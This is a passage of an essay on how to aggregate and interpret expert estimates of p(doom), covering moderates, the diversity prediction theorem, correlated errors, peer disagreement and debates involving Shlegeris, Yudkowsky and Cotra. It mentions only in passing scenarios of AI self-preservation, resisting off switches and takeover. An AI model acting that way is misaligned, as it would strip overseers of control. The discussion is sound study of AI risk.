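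Being unsure does not lead to any particular number. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might say 50%, as if for a coin toss. If they instead give 50% to each of three steps necessary for doom, they get 12.5%, and with six steps they get 1.6%.

The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2019), in *The Two Kinds of Moderate*, makes a similar distinction in politics. If 0 is the far-left answer to a question and 100 the far-right one, an "intentional moderate" answers close to 50 every time. An "accidental moderate" decides each question separately, so the answers are scattered but also average about 50. For example, answers of 45, 50, 50 and 55 have the same average as answers of 5, 10, 90 and 95.

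Hugo is an intentional moderate. As Graham points out, intentional moderates have to move with the median to stay moderate. Ben is closer to an accidental moderate, but because p(doom) is a single question, his strong opinions show only in the reasons for his answer. Gina fits neither type, because her answers to the separate questions are all near the middle but she reached them herself.

Graham says that nearly all the most impressive people he knows are accidental moderates, and he thinks it fair to call intentional moderates cowards. His acquaintances are weak evidence, and Hugo may have a better reason than cowardice. Someone who knows little about AI might sensibly rely on people who know more, if they choose those people well.

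The political scientist David Broockman found many voters like Graham's accidental moderates. In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), he argued that ideology scores often measure how consistently people side with the left or the right, rather than how extreme their opinions are. A voter who wants the government to take over all health care and deport every illegal immigrant may score the same as a voter who wants to leave both policies roughly as they are. A politician who offered centrist policies would fail to please the first voter on either issue.

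Anthony Fowler and colleagues estimated in *Moderates* (2023) that many Americans who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers really do hold views near the middle, so Broockman's finding does not mean that all apparent centrists are secretly extreme. Telling the two kinds of centrist apart takes several questions, with answers that show how far a person would go as well as which side they take.

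Many people also have mixed opinions about AI, like the ambivalent scientists in Bao's survey. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad future.

There is less evidence about how many people answer as Hugo does. If many do, surveys will partly measure the influence of earlier surveys, and more people will adopt each published median. Something similar may already be happening with language models. Kauk put the plain AI Impacts question to 241 of them in November 2026. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%.

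Kauk thinks these answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train the models. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Someone who asks a chatbot for a sensible estimate will therefore probably get a figure near 10%, and may conclude that informed people broadly agree on it.

### A centre that few people hold

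The centre describes a group poorly when the group has split into two camps, because most members may be far from it. Even without a clear split, it may describe only a minority. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was between zero and 10%, but only 27% of respondents gave an answer in that range. The rest answered either zero or at least 10%, which is at least double the median.

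The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned specialists is a more extreme case, partly by design. Suppose for simplicity that everyone in its two groups of 11 gave their group's final median, 0.12% or 20%. The mean of all 22 estimates would be about 10%, and so would the median, which for an even number of people is halfway between the two middle answers. The pooled odds would give 1.7%, but no participant would hold either the 10% or the 1.7% view. Adding one more sceptic would lower the median to 0.12%, while adding one more concerned participant instead would raise it to 20%.

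## Whether the centre is more likely to be right

The middle-ground fallacy is the assumption that the truth lies between two positions just because they are opposed. If one witness says a train left at noon and another says it left at two, it probably did not leave at one. A middle position may still be correct, but it needs support besides its place in the middle.

The fallacy is easy to commit with p(doom) because any two percentages have a midpoint. But doom either happens or it doesn't, so an estimate of 50% is a judgement that the evidence is evenly balanced, not a compromise between the outcomes in the way that a moderate tax rate is a compromise between a high one and a low one. The evidence may instead support 1% or 90%.

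The best argument for the centre is that people's errors may cancel out. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton analysed a contest at a livestock show, where visitors had guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was within 1% of the true weight, because some people had guessed too high and others too low. Estimates of doom might scatter in the same way around the probability that the evidence supports. If so, someone who couldn't tell which experts' estimates were too high could do better by averaging them all than by picking one.

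### What averaging guarantees

The social scientist Scott Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that groups predict better when their members think in different ways. He relies on an equation that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's error = average individual error − diversity

Each error is the squared difference between an estimate and the truth, which is 1 if doom happens and 0 if it doesn't. The crowd's estimate is the mean of the individual estimates, and diversity is their average squared difference from that mean. Suppose one person says 1% and another says 90%. Their mean is 45.5%.

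| Squared error | If doom happens | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who says 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| Person who says 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Average of the two | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Mean estimate, 45.5% | 0.297 | 0.207 |

Diversity, the gap between the last two rows, is 0.198 in both cases. The mean therefore does better than the average member whatever happens, but never better than the person nearer the truth. The average of two guesses at an ox's weight can beat both guesses because the weight can lie between them, whereas doom either happens or doesn't, so the outcome is always at one end of the scale.

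Doing better than the average member is also easy. Someone who knows nothing about AI and says 50% has an error of 0.25 whether or not doom happens, which is also lower than the average error of these two people.

Yudkowsky made a more general objection in a 2007 essay, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*. He pointed out that the theorem is just algebra, and would hold even if we treated the brightness of fireflies as estimates of something. The theorem also depends on squaring the errors. If we take their square roots instead, the mean of 45.5% does worse than the average member. It scores 0.74 against the members' average of 0.66 if doom happens, and 0.67 against 0.52 if it doesn't, where lower is better.

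Yudkowsky is right that the theorem gives us no information about experts in particular. But the square root of the error is a bad way to score probabilities, because it rewards people for saying 0% or 100% instead of what they believe. The two common methods, squared error and logarithmic scoring, reward people for saying what they believe, and under both the mean scores better than the members do on average. So if you had to choose between adopting the mean and believing one of the two people at random, the mean would be the safer choice. But if you thought the person who says 1% was nine times as likely as the other to have judged the evidence correctly, your estimate should be about 10%, not the mean of 45.5%.

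People sometimes conclude from the theorem that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate. Romaniega (2023), in a critique of Page's work, calls this kind of reasoning a basic mathematical error. Changing a group's diversity means changing its members' estimates, and so their errors. If our two people had said 80% and 90% and doom happened, their diversity would be tiny, but the error of their mean would be 0.02 instead of 0.297.

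Real crowds have a mixed record. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) examined almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts that professional economists had made for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The mean forecast beat every individual in less than 2% of cases, and beat most of them in less than 70%. In one case it was worse than about 85% of the individuals. Errors were larger when the economists disagreed more, probably because they disagree more about harder questions.

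When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no shared bias, the mean beat most individuals nearly every time, so the real economists must often have been wrong in the same direction. Their mean was still a better choice than an economist picked at random, but they were forecasting familiar quantities and learned the results within about a year. People who estimate p(doom) have never had that kind of feedback.

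### How many opinions a crowd contains

Lecture slides by Page give a second equation, which shows when averaging works. If *n* people make estimates, the expected squared error of their mean is

bias² + variance / *n* + covariance × (*n* − 1) / *n*

The bias is the error people share on average, the variance measures how much each person's error varies, and the covariance measures how much their errors vary together. Adding people shrinks only the variance term. If a thousand people all underestimate the danger by the same amount, their average underestimates it by that amount too.

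Even without any bias, errors that vary together make a crowd less useful than its size suggests. Suppose that the errors all have the same variance and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the mean is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* times the variance of one person's error. For *m* independent people it would be 1 / *m* times, so the crowd is worth

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

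independent opinions.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A hundred opinions with a correlation (*r*) of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones, and the opinions of the 2,778 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey would hardly be worth more at that correlation. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same formula for experts who give probabilities, and notes that the limit for a large group is 1 / *r*. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low".

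### Whether estimates of doom are independent

Nobody knows how correlated the errors in people's p(doom) estimates are. Measuring this would take many similar questions whose answers we already knew. The wide spread of estimates doesn't show that people think independently, because an error they all share moves every estimate by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

There are good reasons to expect a substantial correlation. People who write about AI risk read many of the same arguments and watch the same systems improve. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned specialists, participants on both sides expected to be influenced if their peers changed their minds.

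Selection can push a group's centre in either direction. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to become safety researchers, while people who find the idea absurd are unlikely to spend years studying it. A high median among safety researchers may therefore reflect who chose the field as much as what they learned there. Selection can lower the median at AI companies, because people who come to think the work is too dangerous may leave, as Coxon did. Money and professional pride also give those who stay some reason to think their work is safe.

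Combining the two groups would remove these biases only if they were about equally strong, and we have no way to check that. Selection does not prove that either group is wrong, though. Doctors worry about smoking more than most people do, and some may have become doctors because of that worry, but smoking is still dangerous.

### When the best estimate is outside the range

If people's errors are independent, the best combined estimate may lie outside the range of their individual estimates rather than in the middle. Kahn gives the example of an event that initially seems as likely as not, to which two slightly overconfident experts assign probabilities of 70% and 80%. If their errors are very highly correlated, the best combined estimate is 76%, because both experts are reporting much the same evidence. If their errors are independent, it is 88%, higher than either expert's figure, because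 each has separate evidence that points the same way.

This matters a lot when probabilities are low. For example, two well-calibrated people might both put the probability of doom at 10%, based on entirely separate evidence.

| Where both people started | Effect of each person's evidence on the odds | Combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | multiplies them by 11 | 55% |
| 10% | none | 10% |
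| 50% | divides them by 9 | 1.2% |

Any average of two 10% forecasts is 10%, so averaging cannot distinguish these cases. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) argues that measures of central tendency, such as means and medians, are inefficient because they do not add up the different information that forecasters have.

Most of the evidence about AI risk is public, so two people who both estimate 10% probably reached that figure from shared evidence, and a combined estimate of 55% would usually count the same arguments twice. But AI companies' staff may have seen unreleased systems, and specialists in biology or computer security know things that most AI researchers do not, so we should add some of their evidence together rather than average it. To combine estimates well, we would need to know what each person based their estimate on, which surveys rarely record.

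### Disagreement between equals

An average gives everyone's opinion the same weight. Philosophers disagree about whether people should give an epistemic peer's opinion the same weight as their own when the peer disagrees with them. Richard Feldman defined an epistemic peer as someone just as sensible and careful as oneself who has reviewed the same information.

In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, so Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and consider the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own. Adam Elga defends a general rule of this kind, the "equal weight view". Under this rule, two peers who put the probability of doom at 1% and 90% should move a long way towards each other.

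Thomas Kelly objects that this rule leaves out the evidence that the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a p(doom) of 5%. One person judges it correctly and says 5%, while the other says 85%. If they split the difference, both end up at 45%, which moves the first person 40 points away from what the evidence supports. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is some evidence of a mistake, but he thinks the original evidence still counts, so the person who judged it well should move less.

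Kelly's view may correctly describe who is being reasonable, but it is hard to use as advice, because someone who misjudged the evidence may feel just as sure as someone who judged it well. It is even less useful to an onlooker who can't assess the arguments. For that person, giving equal weight to experts who seem equally good is a reasonable starting point.

The prominent people in the AI debate may not count as peers by each other's standards. In Elga's sense, someone is your peer on a question if, setting aside your own reasoning about it, you think they are as likely as you to get it right. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi explains in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* that this lets political opponents avoid compromise, because they can set aside their reasoning about one issue and still think the other person is wrong about many others. Yudkowsky could likewise set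 aside the question of extinction and still think LeCun is wrong about how hard alignment is. The more closely beliefs about AI form an axis, the easier it is for people at each end to dismiss people at the other.

When only one side is willing to compromise, the centre also shifts towards the other side. In a later paper, *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, Joshi accepts that disagreement from anyone more reliable than chance puts some pressure on us to moderate, but he worries about opponents who refuse to. If the person at 1% moves to their mean of 45.5% and the person at 90% doesn't move, the new mean is about 68%, even though neither has offered any new evidence about AI.

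### Beliefs that come in packages

Joshi's main argument gives people a reason to doubt themselves even if they have no peers on the other side. He starts from a survey of 406 Americans about nine political issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Most of these issues seem logically unrelated, yet the answers were correlated, and a single component explained 44% of the variation.

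If one side is right about all nine issues, the other must be wrong about all nine. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that, because laypeople guessing on a hard true-or-false physics exam would still get about half the answers right. To be wrong nearly every time, a group would need something that misleads it on one unrelated subject after another, and Joshi finds it hard to think of anything that would. He considers it more likely that both sides acquired their sets of views in some way that doesn't track the truth. Committed partisans should therefore be less confident in their views.

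Joshi makes an exception for related questions, where one basic mistake can cause many errors. An engineer who uses the wrong value for the moon's gravity, for example, will get every part of a landing wrong. If a single principle lies behind all of a side's opinions, the fact that they come as a package is no special reason to doubt them.

Many beliefs about AI risk probably fall under this exception. If AI systems turn out to be agents with goals of their own, someone who thought of them as tools may be wrong about off switches, self-preservation and takeovers for the same reason. Joshi's argument is stronger against packages of beliefs about unrelated subjects. The beliefs that AI is useless, that using it is immoral and that it could never threaten humanity have little logical connection. Anyone who holds all three with great confidence, as do most of their friends, should ask how they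 came to hold all three.

Brian Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, draws the opposite conclusion about packages of views. He imagines a large population in which some people think for themselves and others copy all their opinions from a randomly chosen leader. The independent thinkers are each more likely than not to be right about any given question. With nine questions and a 60% chance of being right about each, only 1% of them get everything right (0.6⁹). But any particular set of answers with one mistake is rarer, at 0.7%, so the most common set of answers among independent thinkers is the correct one. If there are two clusters, one consists of a leader's followers and the other of independent thinkers who are right. Learning that you belong to a cluster should therefore make you more confident that you are right about everything.

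The increase may be small, however. Suppose 30% of the population copies one leader, who is wrong about something, and the other 70% think for themselves. The cluster at the truth then contains only 0.7% of the population. Someone who knows only that they belong to one of the two clusters has about a 2% chance of being right about everything, up from 1%. Hedden's model also assumes that everyone is better than chance on every question and that independent thinkers don't share mistakes, and neither assumption is safe for an event with no precedent.

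People may also copy their own side because they want to be right. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people trust fellow partisans because they infer that those partisans are more likely to be correct. That motive is reasonable, but opinions formed this way are still not independent.

None of this favours middling estimates. Joshi advises people to become less sure of their package of views or to read more widely, and someone who follows this advice could end up with strong opinions from both sides, like Graham's accidental moderates.

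### Moderate work and moderate beliefs

In August 2025, Shlegeris started an argument about whether moderates think more clearly. His post, *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, defines radicals as people who seek costly restrictions on AI development, such as Pause AI campaigners. Moderates like him look for relatively cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt.

Shlegeris argued that moderates benefit from an informed audience. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI and notice if he bluffs or makes a weak argument. They often teach him something, and he can see whether they act on his requests. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention is harder to get. These audiences reward confidence and slogans, and give radicals less reason to learn the details. He agreed that working with companies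 can make moderates too friendly to them, and said his argument was not a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates had already made serious mistakes, citing two examples from Open Philanthropy: Carlsmith's 5% estimate and a median forecast of AGI around 2050. He argued that social pressure selects for people who believe "nice-sounding moderate things", but the truth need not be moderate, so anyone who follows the evidence will end up looking extreme to those people. He did not claim that extreme views are usually right, and he criticised Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.9999%, which he thought rested on a bad proof.

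Some commenters thought that Yudkowsky had changed the subject. One distinguished "believing only moderate things" from "adopting moderate strategies", and said that Shlegeris had defended only the strategies. Shlegeris himself illustrates the difference. He works on precautions that are easy to implement, but his post describes AI companies as lumbering towards the destruction of the world, and in 2026 he gave a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year.

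Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, added that examples of moderates who were badly wrong do not refute a claim about the advantages of moderate work, just as examples of mistaken radicals would not prove it. He and Shlegeris also corrected Yudkowsky's description of Carlsmith's report, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Greenblatt nevertheless agreed that the report was wrong in important ways, and said he had thought so at the time.

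A better objection to Shlegeris is that the company staff he talks to can correct him about what their engineers would accept, but have no special experience of whether superintelligence would kill everyone. One commenter compared his argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Another pointed out that he gets feedback on reality as company staff interpret it, so he may absorb their assumptions along with their knowledge. A moderate's job is probably good training for judging which precautions are practical, but it is much less useful for estimating p(doom).

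Whether a position is called radical also depends on what other people believe. One commenter noted that few people would call it radical to stop AI if everyone agreed that it was about to kill them.

The discussion then turned to hindsight. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended Yudkowsky by comparing the Open Philanthropy reports to a published proof that mathematicians later find to be false. A counterexample may alert them to the flaw, but a careful reader could have found it earlier. They should then ask what kind of thinking made everyone miss it. For the two reports, Yudkowsky blamed a desire to sound moderate.

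Another commenter replied that these things had not been obvious to him. He thought people should give credit for correct predictions but ignore later claims that the answer had been obvious, because nearly anything can seem obvious in hindsight.

Both have a point. Looking for a flaw in past reasoning is useful, but the flaw has to be visible in the reasoning itself. Nobody has found a counterexample to Carlsmith's 5%, because the events it describes have neither happened nor become impossible. Even if the 2050 forecast proves badly wrong, we still won't know whether its author wanted to sound moderate or made an ordinary mistake about technology.

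### The record of middle forecasts

The forecast that Yudkowsky attacked came from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. People usually call it "bio anchors" because it used biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world. Its comparisons ranged from the processing a human brain does in one lifetime to all the processing done over the course of evolution. Cotra then estimated when someone would be able to afford that much computing, with a median of about 2050.

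A median of 2050 now looks late to many people who follow AI closely, and Cotra moved hers to about 2040 in 2022. But the report also gave about a 25% chance that such AI would arrive by 2040, according to a commenter on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. And 2050 is still a middle view in some groups. It was the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, though the two studies defined the technology differently.

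Yudkowsky had disagreed with the report in advance. In the discussion of the epistemic advantages of working as a moderate, a commenter quoted his 2021 admission that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Yudkowsky declined to name a year, but another commenter supposed that it was 2040. In that case, he gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2040 and Cotra gave 25%. If such AI arrives by then, he will have given the outcome twice the probability that she did. This would be real evidence in his favour, but not much, because it is a single event.

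Other central forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and specialists about 9%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey collectively gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and those in the 2023 survey gave the same chance by 2047. A shift of 13 years in a single year suggests that many researchers had been wrong in the same direction, and averaging forecasts cannot remove an error they share.

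People further from the centre have made mistakes too. Commenters on Shlegeris's post noted that Yudkowsky had described AI going from being able to do almost no intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Instead, AI systems have spent years passing through the range of human ability. So the record supports expecting faster progress than the median forecaster did, but it does not show that the most extreme forecasters were the most reliable.

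Being wrong about timelines does not settle how large the risk is, because p(doom) depends on more than when someone builds powerful AI. Carlsmith's first two stages cover whether people can build the relevant systems and have strong incentives to do so. If we raise both probabilities to 100% and keep his others the same, his estimate rises from about 5% to about 10%. To reach Soares's 75%, we would also have to be much more pessimistic about alignment and about people's ability to contain the damage.

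Faster progress could also make those later stages more dangerous. A habit of choosing comfortable numbers could also have lowered Carlsmith's other figures, as Yudkowsky suspects. But someone can correctly predict the speed of AI progress by extrapolating trends in computing power, without any view on whether the resulting systems will be safe. A good record on timelines is evidence about a person's p(doom) only to the extent that the same reasoning produced both.
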